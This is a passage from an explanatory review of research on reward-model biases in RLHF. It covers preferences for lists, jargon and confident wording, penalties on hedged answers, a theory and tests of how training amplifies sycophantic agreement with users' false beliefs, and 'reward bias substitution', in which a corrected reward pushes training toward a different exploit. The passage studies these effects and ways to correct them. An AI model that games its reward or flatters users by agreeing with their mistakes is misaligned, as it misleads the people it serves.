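*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) came closer to this design by testing four reward models that shared a known training set. In 2,500 comparisons from that set, responses with a list beat responses without one 65.5% of the time, and responses with jargon beat responses without it 54.4% of the time.

The researchers then had a language model rewrite responses to add one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Models chose the version with a list in 89.5% of these controlled pairs. This figure isn't directly comparable to the raters' 65.5%, because a reward model gives a response the same score every time. If it had learned exactly the margin that corresponds to 65.5%, which is 0.64, and nothing else differed, it would score the version with the list higher in every pair. A reward model that copied the labels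 faithfully could therefore produce the 89.5%, so the figure doesn't show that training amplified the raters' preference.

The comparison with new human votes on the controlled pairs is more informative. For lists, the reward models disagreed with the majority of three raters only about 15% of the time, so people did seem to like lists. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed more than half of the time. Across the five features in the study, the reward models tended to prefer responses with more of the feature (a correlation of +0.36), while people, if anything, slightly preferred responses with less of it (−0.12).

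A possible explanation is that jargon and broad claims appeared alongside something raters valued in the original pairs, such as expertise or wide coverage. The reward model could then predict the labels from the jargon without learning why raters preferred the response. In that case, the raters' judgements needn't have been biased. The error would have come from what the reward model learned from them, and better raters would not have prevented it.

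To correct this, Bharadwaj and colleagues added rewritten pairs to the training data and marked the response with more jargon, vagueness or padding as the loser. Further training on these pairs lowered disagreement with human majorities from 39.4% to 32.5% without reducing overall performance on RewardBench.

### Hedging in newer reward models

Fein and colleagues show that newer reward models still penalize hedges. They tested OpenAssistant's 2023 model and four newer ones that were near the top of a public leaderboard when they wrote. They compared "The answer is..." with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is..." on questions with known answers, and measured how often a right answer scored above a wrong one. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost when only the right answer had a hedge.

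| Reward model | Accuracy lost, original model | Accuracy lost, after correction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 0.8 |

The newer models lost far more accuracy than the old one, partly because the old one could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones to begin with.

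A reward model can reasonably score a direct right answer above a hedged one, since the direct answer is more useful. But it should also score a hedged right answer above a confident wrong one, and a hedged wrong answer above a confident wrong one. The original models usually got the last comparison wrong. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged wrong answer higher only 2.4% of the time.

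The correction works inside the network. Just before a reward model outputs its score, it represents the response as a long list of numbers, $\mathbf{h}$. The researchers averaged these lists over hedged answers and over plain ones, subtracted one average from the other, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction, $\mathbf{p}$, that tracks hedging. They then removed the part of each response's representation that lies along it:

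$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p} \cdot \mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

The last layer computes the score from what is left. The method needs only a few hundred examples and no retraining.

The correction removed almost all of the average penalty (last column), and average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, stayed at 70.1%. The corrected scores also depended more on whether the reward model could answer the question. On MMLU, when Skywork-Llama-8B could identify the right answer, it scored the plain version of that answer above the hedged one 65% of the time, compared with 34% when it couldn't. Before the correction, both figures were about 99%. Even after the correction, the model scored a hedged wrong answer above a confident wrong answer only 47% of the time.

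The same method partly corrected length bias, which had reversed in the newer models to favour shorter answers. The OpenAssistant model picked the right answer to a mathematics problem 49.5% of the time when that answer was concise, and 83.7% when the researchers had padded it. AllenAI's model, whose developers had tried to remove the bias towards length, picked the right answer 81.2% of the time when it was concise and 56.2% when it was padded. The method raised that model's accuracy on padded answers to 75.5%.

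All five models also favoured answers based on their position in a list of options inside the question. This is different from a bias towards the slot in which a rater sees a response. The correction reduced the list-position bias in some models and left it almost unchanged in others.

We can't tell how much of each of these biases came from human raters. The newer models' developers used both people and AI to select their training data, so a dislike of hedges could have come from either.

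### When do labels make a model more sycophantic?

Agreement with the user has the clearest theory of how a bias in labels becomes a habit of the trained model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, consider a prompt in which the user reveals a false belief. Every response either agrees with the belief or corrects it. Only comparisons between an agreeing response, $y_a$, and a correcting one, $y_c$, can tell a reward model which of the two kinds to favour. The mixed-pair bias statistic averages raters' log-odds over these comparisons:

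$$B(x) = \text{average of } \log\frac{P(y_a \succ y_c \mid x)}{1 - P(y_a \succ y_c \mid x)}$$

The average weights each response by its probability under the starting model. If raters choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in every mixed pair, $B$ is 0.41.

If raters follow the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model fits their choices perfectly, each log-odds term equals the difference between two rewards. $B$ is then the average reward for agreeing minus the average reward for correcting. Shapira and colleagues prove that when this gap is positive, training with a large enough $\beta$ makes the model agree with the false belief more often. A negative gap makes it agree less often. The effect is small if the starting model nearly always agrees or nearly always corrects, because training then has little variation to amplify.

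Counting votes isn't enough to find the sign of $B$. Suppose raters choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine-tenths of mixed pairs, but only 1% of the time in the remaining tenth, where agreeing would be dangerous. The agreeing response wins 54% of the votes overall, but $B$ is −0.09 because the rare heavy losses outweigh the many narrow wins.

The example also shows why the theorem is limited to weak training. Lower values of $\beta$ give more weight to the highest rewards, so the exact condition for agreement to increase is that $e^{r/\beta}$ averages higher among agreeing responses than among correcting ones. With $\beta = 0.1$, the dangerous responses almost vanish, while the odds of each mildly favoured one grow by a factor of 58. If the model agreed half the time at first and all of its corrections had equal rewards, it would end up agreeing 98% of the time, although a developer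 who checked only the sign of $B$, which is negative, would have expected a small improvement.

The reward model's fit can be imperfect, but $B$ must then exceed a threshold that depends on the error. If all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the reward model's estimates are off by two percentage points on average, the threshold is 0.22, which corresponds to raters choosing agreement about 56% of the time in every mixed pair.

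### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's wrong suggestion or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The responses that agreed had the higher average reward on about 30% to 40% of prompts, while the corrections scored higher on most prompts.

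They then divided the prompts by whether agreement had the higher reward and applied best-of-$N$ sampling, which generates $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. As $N$ grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had the higher reward and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. The model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

Part of this result is nearly guaranteed, because choosing responses by a reward that favours agreement tends to select agreement. The test still had some chance of failing, because the researchers measured the reward gap on responses from a different language model. But it covers only the step from reward to behaviour. They didn't calculate $B$ from human votes, so the earlier step, from human votes to reward, relies on the theorem and on older evidence, such as Sharma and colleagues' finding that raters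 tend to choose responses that match the user's views.

Shapira and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, that the bias will be stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, because that person may share the mistake. If they are right, votes from sites such as Arena, where visitors judge answers to their own questions, would produce more sycophantic reward models than labels from people who did not write the prompts.

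Sycophancy is harder to correct than hedging. Fein and colleagues selected questions that each reward model could answer correctly, then added a user's wrong suggestion. The models then favoured the user's answer 24% to 63% of the time. Removing a single direction for agreement didn't solve the problem, because it also reduced agreement with users who were right. For AllenAI's model on MMLU, agreement with wrong suggestions fell from 50% to 36%, but agreement with right suggestions fell from 83% to 37% on questions the model would otherwise have got wrong.

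Shapira and colleagues propose a narrower correction that subtracts a penalty only when a response agrees with a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing such agreement:

$$\lambda = \beta \log \frac{\text{average of } e^{r/\beta} \text{ among agreeing responses}}{\text{average of } e^{r/\beta} \text{ among correcting responses}}$$

or zero if this is negative. When every agreeing response has an advantage of 0.5, the penalty is 0.5, whatever the value of $\beta$. It keeps sycophancy at its starting level and doesn't remove what was already there, which matters if most of it comes from earlier stages of training. It also requires a system that can tell when the user is wrong, and the researchers haven't tried it in training.

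### Can a brand effect survive without the name?

A reward model could pick up a brand effect even if its input never includes the maker's name. If raters saw the names and favoured one maker, that maker's responses would win more often, and the reward model could learn to reward their style.

Suppose raters see the makers' names, and a familiar maker has an advantage of 0.5 in log-odds, so it wins 62% of comparisons with an equally good rival. Its responses open with a one-line summary 80% of the time, and the rival's do so 20% of the time, but the summaries don't affect raters' choices. When only one response in a pair has a summary, the familiar maker wrote it 94% of the time, so the response with the summary wins 61% of these pairs. A reward model trained on these pairs without the names would learn to add 0.44 to the score of a response with a summary, which is most of the brand advantage.

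From then on, the reward model gives the bonus to any response with a summary, whoever wrote it. A new company that trains on these labels would teach its own model to open with summaries, and nobody would find a company's name by examining the reward model. Nobody could identify the cause from the dataset either, because raters who never saw a name but liked summaries could have produced the same labels.

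No published experiment seems to have tested whether visible names affect the style a model learns in this way. The nearest evidence is a test by Fein and colleagues of whether reward models favour text that resembles a particular language model's. They took 4,800 responses to real users' prompts and calculated the probability that each of ten language models assigned to each response. To separate a model's style from text that every model finds easy to predict, they subtracted the median result for the other nine from that model's result. They then correlated this measure with the reward.

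The correlations were weak on average, with mean absolute values from 0.08 to 0.12, but some were considerably stronger. All five reward models gave higher scores to text that resembled the output of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. The highest of these accounts for about 14% of the variation in the ranking of rewards. Three of the four newer models tended to give lower scores to text that resembled Llama-2-7B's output, and the fourth, AllenAI's, showed no clear tendency.

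The test didn't measure a brand effect. The raters behind these datasets may never have seen a model's name, and Qwen2.5-7B may simply write more like a good answer than Llama-2-7B does, since the test didn't hold quality constant. The reward models also didn't consistently favour related models. The one built on Qwen3-0.6B gave slightly lower scores to text in that model's style. Fein and colleagues couldn't test models from OpenAI or Anthropic, whose names raters are most likely to know, because the method needs a model's word-by-word probabilities.

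A direct test would be to collect two sets of labels for the same pairs, one with names shown and one without, and train a reward model on each. If the first model scored new, unnamed responses in the familiar maker's style higher than the second did, the raters' brand bias would have reached the reward model.

### What happens when developers correct one bias

A corrected reward model can look unbiased on a test set and still produce a worse language model. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested this by training a small Llama model with reinforcement learning and subtracting a length penalty from the reward. The strongest penalty was 8 points per 100 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. They repeated each setting four times.

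| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended questions | 56% | 41% |

The responses got shorter, as intended, but the model became more confident and much less accurate, though its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution: when a correction makes one way of getting a high reward less effective, training shifts the model towards another. Hedging takes up words, so a length penalty also discourages it, and the reward model already favoured confident wording. The experiment shows that the penalty caused the changes, but some of the lost accuracy could come from shorter answers rather than greater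 confidence. The penalty was also large relative to real differences in quality.

The runs without a penalty used a $\beta$ of only 0.02 and Skywork-Llama-8B, which loses 27 points of accuracy when the right answer has a hedge. Given the formula for the best solution, one would expect confidence to rise sharply, but stated confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels. The runs were short, and the starting model had already gone through preference training, so it may have had few hedges left to lose. A confidence rating is also a different measure from the wording of an answer. Even so, the results are a reason not to treat a bias in the reward model as proof that the language model trained with it will have the same bias.

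A correction that reduces a bias across a dataset can still fail among answers to the same prompt. One method adjusts rewards so that they no longer correlate with length across a dataset. When Fein and colleagues tested it, the average correlation fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-$N$ sampling and reinforcement learning compare answers to the same prompt, and within prompts some correlations became stronger or changed sign. When one reward model chose the best of 64 answers to each mathematics problem, the adjustment lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9%. Removing a direction from the network did better in this test, raising average accuracy across the five reward models from 62.1% to 62.8%. For open-ended prompts, it improved results with four of the five.

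A correction can also change the scale of the rewards. Removing the hedging direction from Skywork-Llama-8B reduced the average gap between its rewards for good and bad responses from 20.2 points to 5.2. Training with the same $\beta$ would then change the language model much less, so overconfidence could fall simply because the model had changed less.

Some methods act earlier, on the labels or on the reward model's training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) builds a correction for noisy labels and for length and style biases into the reward model. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of human labels to correct a large set of AI-made ones. It treats the human labels as the truth, so if the raters dislike hedges, the correction would preserve that dislike.

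Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of test responses can always distinguish a successful bias correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere or does harm, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response. The outcome also depends on which responses the starting language model tends to produce, and a fixed test set doesn't contain that information. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough evidence to rule out that the bias had moved elsewhere.

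They recommend testing the corrected reward model with best-of-$N$ sampling or a short training run, using at least two different starting models, and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy as well as accuracy. Such a test would have caught the fall from 56% to 41%, but it can rule out substitution only among the measured features.
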